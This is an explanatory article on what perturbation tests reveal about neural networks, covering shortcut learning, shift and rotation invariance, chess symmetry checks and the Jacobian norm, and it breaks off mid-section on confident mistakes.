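# What sensitivity to changed inputs reveals about neural networks

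## What is a perturbation test, and what can it show?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce another list of numbers. The arithmetic depends on the network's parameters, of which a large network has billions. A training program feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs mostly match. The finished network may give good answers, but nobody has written down the rule it uses to get them. A perturbation test is a way to learn something about that rule from outside, by changing something on purpose and measuring how much the output changes.

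Classifiers are the easiest networks to test like this, because they choose from a fixed list of answers. A classifier gives each answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. If a small change to the picture lowers the "cat" logit to 1, the classifier still picks "cat", but with a probability of about 73%. The scores can therefore change considerably without changing the answer, so an experimenter who records only the answer can miss the effect of a perturbation.

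Before training, developers usually split their data at random into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy on new examples. The generalisation gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data from the same source. A network that classifies 100% of its training images and 93% of its test images correctly has a gap of about 7 percentage points.

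A small gap suggests that the network will perform about as well on more data of the same kind. It can perform very differently on inputs from a different source, which researchers call out-of-distribution data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

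They also built a toy version, in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test images with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the objects moved elsewhere. At least three rules would have fitted the original data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test images from the same source would not have shown which rule the network had learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same ambiguity in full-sized systems for vision, language and medicine. They retrained networks with only trivial differences, such as a new random starting point, and got nearly equal test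 scores but different behaviour on inputs designed to probe it.

### The four choices behind a test

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input or to the training set. Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given perturbation. If the output stays the same under some transformation of the input, the network is invariant to it. A test's designer must decide what to change, by how much, what to measure, and what the correct response would be.

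Jacobs (2020), in *Sensie*, describes a software tool that automates most of this procedure. The user picks a transformation, such as rotation, and a series of sizes. The tool applies each size to the whole test set, records the average score that the network gives the correct class, plots score against size and estimates the slope. A flat curve would mean that the network is insensitive to rotation. For the handwritten-digit classifier in the example, the curve is not flat, which Jacobs calls a "feature (or bug)" of the training. The plot can't show which it is, because tolerance of a slight tilt is desirable but a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

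Rotating an input leaves the network's parameters fixed. An experimenter can instead remove an example from the training set, train again, and compare the new network's output with the old one's. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines the influence of an example as this difference. Retraining in this way reveals something about where the network's function came from, whereas an input test examines the function as it stands. It also takes far more computation, because changing an input requires only running the network once more. Removing each example in turn requires one training run per example, which, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out, is infeasible for large language models.

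An experimenter must also decide how much to change the input. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged photographs in 15 ways, including fog, blur and altered brightness, each at five levels of severity. Many different changes have the same size, so the experimenter still has to choose which to test. They can draw changes at random and report the average effect, or search for the single change that does the most harm. Consistency, the average-case measure, is the share of randomly chosen perturbations that leave the answer unchanged. Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs whose answer no permitted perturbation can change.

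Tests with random changes and tests with worst-case changes can give opposite results for the same network. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of the test images correctly. Under random noise of radius 0.03 (each pixel value may shift by up to about 3% of its range), it kept 97.64% of its correct answers, and at radius 0.12 it kept 47.07%. Its accuracy was 0.0% under the strongest of the attacks they ran, which are programs that search for the most damaging small change.

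Small changes chosen to do harm can shift a network's score far more than random changes of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose that a network's score were simply a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either +1 or −1, and that each number could move up or down by ε. Random moves mostly cancel, so their combined effect is typically around √3,072 × ε, or 55ε. Someone who knows the weights can move every number in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 3,072ε. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they also have directions in which many tiny changes reinforce one another, and random noise hardly ever follows them. A search that finds no harmful change does not rule one out either. Ruling it out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the answer.

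It is not obvious what a perturbation test should measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image gradually brightens, tilts or slides sideways, and counted how often the network's answer changed from one frame to the next. This count doesn't require correct labels, but a network that mistakes a goldfinch for a lemon in every frame gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only images that the network initially classified correctly.

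### When the output ought to change

Low sensitivity is good only where the correct answer stays the same. A digit classifier should ignore a change in brightness, which alters nearly every pixel, but it should respond when somebody closes the open side of a 3 to make an 8, which alters only a few. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two failures. In the first, the classifier's answer changes when the correct answer has not. In the second, its answer stays the same when the correct answer has changed. For example, the researchers turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and classifiers that were too invariant still answered 3. Training a network to resist all small pixel changes can fix the first failure but worsen the second, because distance in pixels is a poor guide to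 what an image depicts.

A perturbation test needs a stated expectation, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets out two kinds of expectation for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Its invariance test swapped one place name for another in messages to airlines, which should not change the verdict. Google's commercial system changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. Its directional test added a phrase such as "You are lame", which should not make the verdict more positive. The verdict became more positive, by more than a small tolerance, in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires anyone to label the original messages, because each compares two outputs of the same system.

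Those systems date from 2019, but missing sensitivity is easy to find in much newer ones. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made pairs of realistic pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They asked 16 models that accept both images and text to give the count in each picture. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures, which alone would suggest that the models can count, but only 49.5% on the altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On the altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number for that animal or object, whereas errors due only to poor counting would be scattered. The main runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of the models raised their accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

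### Shape, colour and three models

In a made-up example, two models learn to tell squares from circles using training data in which every square is red and every circle is blue. Model A classifies by shape and Model B by colour. Both score 100% on the training data and on test data from the same source, where the colours follow the same pattern. Swapping the colours, so that squares are blue and circles are red, leaves Model A at 100% but drops Model B to 0%.

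New data will rarely be that perverse. Suppose that in some new source colour agrees with shape in 60% of cases. Model A scores 100% there. Model B is right exactly when colour agrees, so it scores 60%. In general, if the two cues agree in a share q of cases,

accuracy = q × (accuracy where the cues agree) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where they conflict).

We can measure the last of these accuracies with the perturbation test, but not with the original data, which contained no conflicts. The formula then holds for any q, if the new source differs from the old in no other way that affects the network.

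Real networks often behave like Model B. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network on images of simple objects in three classes, with colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicting the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. The networks' answers matched the colour almost 100% of the time. For two of the three network types, the answers matched each of the other cues only 33.3% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three classes. Nothing in such training data favours shape over colour. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that a network's choice depends on both how reliably a cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

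Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, did much the same with shape and surface texture, varying how often the two matched in training. When the match rate in training was high, a small transformer scored 100% on images where texture matched shape and 3.8% on images where they conflicted. With these figures and q = 0.6, the formula gives a predicted score of about 62%, nearly the same as Model B's.

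Model C uses shape when the background is plain and colour when the background has a pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy. Its last column assumes that half of the new images have plain backgrounds.

| Model | Same source as training | Recoloured, plain background | Recoloured, patterned background | New source, colour agrees in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
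| B (colour) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| C (depends on background) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

An experimenter who recolours objects only on plain backgrounds will mistake Model C for Model A and expect 100% on the new source, when the true figure is 80%.

Testing the background as well would not help if the experimenter changes only one thing at a time. Suppose the original image shows a red square on a plain background. If only the square's colour changes, to blue, Model C uses shape and answers correctly. If only the background changes, Model C uses colour and is still correct, because red still goes with squares. If both change, it answers "circle". In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) derive the result that a network invariant to each of two changes separately is also invariant to both together. This seems to rule out Model C's behaviour, but the derivation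 assumes that the attributes of the data vary independently, and in the starting images colour and shape always vary together. Most datasets in which everything varies independently were built by researchers for that purpose.

### What researchers infer from the results

A perturbation test measures how much particular changes to particular inputs affect a network's output. Researchers usually want to know more than that, and they infer the rest.

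One might infer a network's mechanism, meaning how it arrives at its answer, from its sensitivity to changed inputs. Lubana and colleagues connect the two by definition, calling two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. Recolouring separates Model A from Model B, but it does not show that Model A works by shape. A network that counted corners would also pass the recolouring test, and so would one that measured how much of the image the object fills, if the squares happened to be larger. The test rules out colour, at least on the images the experimenter tried, but it does not show which of the remaining rules the network follows.

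Sensitivity can also help predict how well a network will do on unseen data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of image classifiers and found that those with a lower Jacobian norm, a measure of sensitivity to very small changes, tended to do better on new images. They warn against extending this result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect the right function to be insensitive. Such a prediction can rest on a correlation across many networks, without any account of the mechanism inside them. Knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict a score, because someone who knows that Model B classifies by colour still has to find out how often colour and shape agree in the new data.

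## What do shifts, rotations and reflections reveal?

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when shifted one pixel to the left. A tester can therefore compare a classifier's answers before and after the shift without knowing what the photograph shows. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose individual outputs are hard to check.

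Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If inputs satisfy a relation P, their correct answers must satisfy a relation Q, so a model whose outputs violate Q has made at least one mistake. Q can be a relation other than equality. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The check does not show which of two inconsistent forecasts is wrong, and forecasts that pass it may both be wrong.

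### One-pixel shifts

Before 2020, image classifiers were usually convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. When the image shifts, the filters' outputs should shift with it. If the network adds up each filter's outputs over the whole image, an object's position should no longer matter. Developers also train these networks on randomly placed crops of each photograph, a form of data augmentation, so that the same object appears in slightly different places.

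Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six such networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They had four ways of making a one-pixel change:

- cut a random square out of the photograph, as in training, and move the square diagonally by one pixel;
- shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it in a black frame and move it by one pixel;
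- do the same, but fill the black area with colours from the nearby pixels;
- leave the small photograph where it is and change its size by one pixel.

People cannot see the difference between the two versions, but the networks' answers changed in up to about 30% of cases. One copy of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its answer for 14% of the cropped squares and 29% of the small photographs on black. For a copy from another software package, the figures were 6% and 20%. These are average-case figures, because nobody had searched for harmful changes. A 29% rate of changed answers is the same as a consistency of 71%. Azulay and Weiss also measured the probability of the top answer, to check that the changes were not all near-ties between two classes. For the first copy of ResNet50, that probability moved by about 9 percentage points on average when the photograph was on black.

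The test is fair even though a small photograph in a black frame looks unlike anything in the training set, because a network that was invariant by design would give the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy. These networks were not invariant, and Azulay and Weiss gave two reasons why neither their design nor their training had made them so.

### Why subsampling breaks invariance

To save computation, convolutional networks discard most of their intermediate values, for instance by keeping only every second one. This is called subsampling. A filter that responds only when a dog's nose is exactly at its centre might output 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 along one row. If the network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, it loses the 1, and the kept values sum to 0. If the picture shifts one pixel to the left, the 1 moves to the third place and is kept, so the sum is 1.

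Signal processing has a standard remedy, which is to blur before subsampling. Let r(x) be the filter's output at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. If r is smooth enough, a fixed interpolation curve B recovers the discarded values from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of B(x − xᵢ) over all x and is the same for every i. The left side does not change when the image shifts, so the sum of the kept values does not change either. "Smooth enough" has an exact meaning, which comes from the sampling theorem: the sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in r. Where a signal has finer detail than that, the kept values misrepresent it, an effect known as aliasing.

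Blurring would be enough to solve the problem in a purely linear system, but neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. The nonlinear step is usually a ReLU, which subtracts a threshold from each value and replaces negative results with zero. The table shows what happens to the nose signal and its shifted copy in a small example from Azulay and Weiss.

| Step | Signal | Its sum | Shifted signal | Its sum |
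|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

(Azulay and Weiss leave the surviving value at 6 instead of subtracting the threshold, which makes the last pair of sums 0 and 6.) Blurring preserves the sums through the subsampling, but the individual values still depend on where the signal fell relative to the grid. The ReLU turns two 4s into 0 but not a 6, so shifting the input changes the sums again.

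Deep networks subsample many times. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the subsampling factors multiply to 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. They also trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if the effects of subsampling accumulate.

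### Why training does not repair it

A network can still learn to be invariant, because a photograph and the same photograph shifted by one pixel are equally likely to appear in training, with the same label. But training rewards invariance only on the training images, which are not a representative sample of possible pictures. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs are centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such data perfectly without learning to recognise a small terrier in the corner of an image.

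If that is the explanation, sensitivity should depend on how much a picture resembles the training set. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 new photographs and compared each one with its ten nearest neighbours among the training images, using the features in a late layer of ResNet50 to measure similarity. The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the prediction was close to zero for the photographs most like their neighbours and approached 0.3 for those least like them. All of the pictures were cropped in the way used in training, so the black frames cannot explain the result. Three different networks trained on the same data showed a similar pattern.

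Confidence could also explain this correlation across photographs. Networks tend to be less confident about unusual photographs, and a less confident answer is easier to change. Measuring the change in probability does not remove the problem, because softmax turns a given change in the logits into a larger change in probability near 50% than near 100%. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicts how sensitive the others are, but the effect seemed weaker than that of typicality. The main cause is probably that learned invariance weakens on images unlike the training data, though confidence may also contribute.

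They then looked at three remedies:

- **Blurring before each subsampling step.** The researcher Richard Zhang had proposed this in 2019, and it helped a great deal on the small CIFAR-10 images but much less on ImageNet. With small photographs in a frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. The ReLU example shows why blurring gives no guarantee.
- **More augmentation.** Networks trained on shrunken and shifted CIFAR-10 images became less sensitive to shifts, but mainly for images made in the same way as the training images.
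- **No subsampling at all.** A small network of this kind, also trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for images of sizes that it had never met. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a matching network with subsampling. The computation would be very expensive for large images.

The last remedy works because it changes which functions the network can compute, whereas augmentation only adds examples for the network to learn from. Azulay and Weiss warn that full invariance might also reduce accuracy, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and a network can exploit that.

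### Bigger models and realistic shifts

Two developments since those networks were built might have solved the problem. Some developers trained much larger models on hundreds of millions or billions of images. Others built networks whose output is mathematically guaranteed not to change under cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves one side reappears on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested both kinds of network with a more realistic shift, like that of a camera turning slightly, where one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. They imitated this by cutting a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel image and changing where they cut it.

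Shifman and Weiss recorded whether shifting an image changed its predicted class. They also ran a stricter test using the model's internal description of the image, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Other systems often use this description from a large vision model instead of the class label. Shifman and Weiss used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the shifted image led to the same match. The table gives the results for one-pixel shifts.

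| Model | Same class, random shift | Same class, worst shift | Same match, random shift | Same match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are the large models, and AFC has the guarantee against cyclic shifts. The "random" columns are consistency and the "worst" columns are worst-case robustness. For DINOv2's match, the difference between them is 22 points, although the only choice left to the adversary is which way to move the image by one pixel. A few unlucky directions per image are enough to produce a large gap. (Later sections return to the reasons why random tests miss worst cases.)

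The match is a demanding measure because two of 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to the one in question, and a trivial change in the description can then swap them. The class labels were far more stable, and DINOv2's labels are close to invariant under a one-pixel shift. AFC never fails on cyclic shifts, but this guarantee is narrow, since a single new column of pixels changed its match for about 10% of images in the worst case. AFC was also less accurate than DINOv2, at 74.9% against 84.1%.

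Shifman and Weiss's own remedy works without changing the network. Their program scores every possible crop of an image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. A shifted image contains almost all the same crops, so the program usually picks the same one and the network receives exactly the same pixels. The scoring rule hardly matters as long as it is fixed, and even a random filter worked. It raised DINOv2's worst-case figure for matches from 62.4% to 94.7% and lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. The complete system is then nearly invariant to one-pixel shifts, but DINOv2 itself has not changed, so a system's invariance can be a poor guide to the function its network computes.

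### Rotation in vision-language models

How a model should respond to a rotated image depends on the question. If a picture is turned upside down, the answer to "What animal is this?" should stay the same, but the answer to "Which way up is this?" should change. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can answer either question, and testers have concentrated on the second.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° anticlockwise and asked models to choose among the four angles. On a set of 50 photographs, humans were right at least 97% of the time for every angle. GPT-5 scored 100% on upright pictures and 81% on upside-down ones, but 41% at 90° and 59% at 270°, and Gemini-2.5-Pro showed a similar pattern. The models could often tell that a picture was on its side, but not which way it had been turned. Extra training on 1,000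 other photographs raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to about 80% on upside-down pictures, while its scores at 90° and 270° kept alternating, with first one higher and then the other.

Knowing how a rotation changes the correct answer can also help make a model more accurate. Niu and colleagues turned each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the model for the angle of each version, subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took a majority vote. Whatever the original angle, two of the four versions are upright or upside down, and the better models recognize those orientations reliably. GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures originally rotated by 270° rose from 21% to 86%.

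How well a model recognizes rotation can depend heavily on what the picture shows. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photographs, 92.3% of sketches and 75.6% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% on photographs because it answered "no" almost every time, rejecting every false pair and accepting only 0.5% of the true ones.

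Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar objects instead of reasoning about geometry. Their design gives this some support. The false pairs showed two different images, so a model could get the photographs right by noticing that one shows a dog and the other a guitar, without considering rotation. The comparison with characters is weaker evidence, because the characters were rotated by 10° to 90° and the photographs by 90°, 180° or 270°. GPT-5.2 also did no better on Times New Roman (74.3%) than on the 50 scripts, most of which must be far less familiar.

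The newest of these tests, *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models could detect that an object had turned and estimate how far. The strongest of 12 models detected rotation with nearly 100% accuracy, yet even rough estimates of the angle were close to chance. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0°, 90° or 180° between 91.8% and 100% of the time. However, a linear classifier given the models' internal values estimated the rotation better than the models did. A network whose output hardly responds to a change may therefore still hold information about it.

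Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, found a related gap in nine small open models between reading rotated strings and predicting how they would read. A picture of "169", for example, reads "691" when turned upside down. Most of the models could read such strings in either position, but when they were shown only the original and had to predict the rotated reading, the best of them was right 6.1% of the time. They also did much worse at predicting than at reading when the strings were given as plain text, so poor image recognition cannot fully explain the gap.

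### Symmetries of the chessboard

Testers can always use human judgement to check a network's answers about photographs. In chess, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and nobody can say with authority what most positions are worth, but the rules determine which positions are worth the same.

Turning or reflecting the board doesn't change how most pieces move. Pawns are an exception because they only move forward. Castling, a special move of the king and a rook, is another exception because both pieces must be on their starting squares. Reflecting the board from left to right moves a king on its starting square from the e-file to the d-file, where it cannot castle. The table lists the conditions under which a transformation preserves the value of a position.

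| Transformation | Condition | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect left to right | Neither side can still castle | Same score |
| Rotate by 90°, 180° or 270°, or reflect any other way | No pawns and no castling | Same score |
| Flip the board top to bottom and exchange the two sides' colours, turn and castling rights | None | Score for White changes sign |

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and took the largest difference in score. The difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and 0.25 in 0.6%. In 0.09%, or about 180 positions, it exceeded 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win.

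Exchanging the two sides affected the scores far less. Among 400,000 positions from a database of real games, the scores differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%. But these positions are closer to what chess engines normally evaluate than random boards without pawns, and this test made only one comparison per position instead of seven, so the two sets of figures can't be used to tell which transformation is harder.

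Fluri and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't involve symmetry. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, yet Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of such cases. Eight times as much search reduced failures across their checks by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

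Failures of this kind need not come from the neural network. An earlier study had reported many symmetry violations in Stockfish, another superhuman engine, when it searched only 10 half-moves ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced that result and then had Stockfish search 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real games. Violations became rare, and almost none exceeded 0.3 of a pawn. Searching deeper did not help on the earlier study's positions, many of which were random or artificial.

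Martin and colleagues traced the remaining differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so a search that stops early has explored different lines. When they edited the program to list corresponding moves in the same order, most of the differences disappeared. They call this dependence on move order a feature of the search and "not a bug". If a position and its reflection get different scores, at least one score is inaccurate, but the cause here is an unfinished search, not a failure of the evaluation function to learn the symmetry. Symmetry tests on a complete engine cannot distinguish these two causes without access to its code.

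Language models fail the same tests far more often. *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) tested six models by giving them chess positions in standard text notation and asking for a score in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers counted a position and its changed version as a consistent pair if their scores were within three pawns of each other, about the value of a knight. After a left-to-right reflection, the share of consistent pairs ranged from 27.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76.0% for DeepSeek Chat. After a 180° rotation of positions without pawns, it ranged from 1.6% to 10.6%.

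Some failures were answers that stayed the same when they should have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one chess position at −450, close to Stockfish's −447. Swapping the colours should have changed the score to about +450, but the model again gave −450.

The reflection figures need some caution. In 349 of the 500 pairs, at least one side could castle in the original position but not in the reflected one, so the two were not strictly equivalent. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs whose two positions Stockfish scored within 0.8 of a pawn of each other, so castling is unlikely to explain a three-pawn disagreement. They also asked each question only once, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs. When they described a position in words instead of notation, 97.4% of GPT-5.1's pairs were consistent, compared with 73.2% after reflection. This suggests that random variation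 explains little of that model's inconsistency after reflection, although the positions in the two tests came from different sources.

The models seem to have failed on rotated positions before evaluating them. They declined to score rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases they reported more than one king on one side, though every position had exactly one of each colour. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to read chess notation in its usual form, with Black's home rows first and White's last. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows where Black normally starts.

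## Are networks that generalise well less sensitive to noise?

Networks that generalise well tend to be less sensitive to noise. Novak and colleagues found this correlation in image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and later researchers found similar correlations in other kinds of network. It is less clear whether low sensitivity causes good generalisation. When experimenters lowered sensitivity directly, accuracy sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same.

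### The Jacobian norm

Unlike a shift or a rotation, random noise changes each input number independently. Its effect on the output therefore depends on how strongly the output responds to each number.

Suppose that a classifier takes in d numbers and gives n probabilities. Let Jᵢⱼ be the derivative of probability i with respect to input number j, meaning the rate at which the one changes with the other. The n × d table of these derivatives is the input-output Jacobian, J. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

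‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²).

The derivatives differ from one input to the next, so Novak and colleagues average the norm over many test images. They don't need the images' labels to do this.

To see what the norm has to do with noise, add an independent random amount Δxⱼ to each input number, with mean 0 and a small variance ε. Probability i then changes by about Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Δxⱼ. Squaring this sum produces terms of the form Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ Δxⱼ Δxₖ. If j and k differ, the term averages to zero, because the two random amounts are independent. If they are the same, Δxⱼ² averages to ε. Only the squared derivatives remain, so

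expected squared change in the output ≈ ε Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ε‖J‖².

For example, a single output with derivatives 3 and 4 has a Jacobian norm of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a variance of 0.0001, so the expected squared change in the output is 0.0025 and a typical change is about 0.05.

The norm measures average sensitivity, which can hide large differences between directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions in which an image can change had a noticeable effect on the last hidden layer. This helps explain why random noise does so much less harm than an attack of the same size.

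### Linear regions

The Jacobian describes a network's slope at one point. Novak and colleagues also measured how often the slope changes. A ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the logits are a linear function of the input. The set of inputs that share one pattern of active units is called a linear region.

A network that computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has two units. Below x = 0, both are off and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are on and the slope is −1. Moving x from −1 to 2 therefore crosses two boundaries, and Novak and colleagues call each crossing a transition.

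To count transitions in a real network, the researchers moved the input in small steps along a closed path, recorded whether each ReLU unit was off (0) or on (1) at each step, and counted the digits that changed. They built the path from sideways shifts of a single test image to keep it close to realistic images. A low Jacobian norm means that the network's function is nearly flat around the data, and a low transition count means that it seldom bends there.

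### The founding study

The first experiment compared a network's behaviour near its training data with its behaviour elsewhere. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then moved the input around three kinds of ellipse and averaged the results across the trained networks. One ellipse ran through random points that don't look like digits, one through three training images of different digits, and one through three training images of the same digit. Sensitivity was uniform along the random ellipse. Along the other two, it dropped sharply near each training image, and between the images it was higher on the ellipse through different digits. The transition count followed the same pattern.

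So it matters where one measures. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks far more complicated than x but is practically constant for x between −0.01 and 0.01, where it never exceeds about 0.00000001.

Next they trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect:

- **Labels.** One network learned the true labels and the other learned random ones.
- **Augmentation.** One saw randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images and the other saw only the originals.
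- **Nonlinearity.** One used ReLU and the other HardSigmoid, whose output cannot rise above 1.
- **Batch size.** One adjusted its parameters after each small batch of images and the other only after the full training set.

The first option in each pair tended to give a smaller generalisation gap and also gave a lower Jacobian norm. Transition counts followed the same pattern in every comparison except batch size. That comparison is also the least controlled, because L-BFGS, the only full-batch method in the experiment, differs from the others in more than batch size.

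For the main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They chose the settings at random, with widths from 1 to 65,536 units per layer and depths from 2 to 65 layers. For CIFAR-10, they analysed the 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly. Among these networks, the Jacobian norm correlated with the generalisation gap. It also did so on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

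Requiring perfect training accuracy was essential because a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat has a Jacobian norm and generalisation gap of zero, but is right only 10% of the time. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, describes the same failure inside a network, where the early layers send every input to a single point and the later layers cannot distinguish between them. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, warn that a noise test is uninformative when the network's accuracy without noise is poor.

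Transition counts did not generally correlate with the gap in the main experiment. The count adds up switches over all units, so a larger network tends to have more of them however well it generalises. The number of parameters was a poor guide too. The network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks have more insensitive solutions available to them, but they did not test this. (A later section asks why training often finds such solutions, in transformers as well.)

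### Confident mistakes

The correlation across networks holds only partly for single images. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm of individual test images against the loss. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

A classifier with two classes is enough to show why. Let p be the probability of class 1. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, z₁ − z₂:

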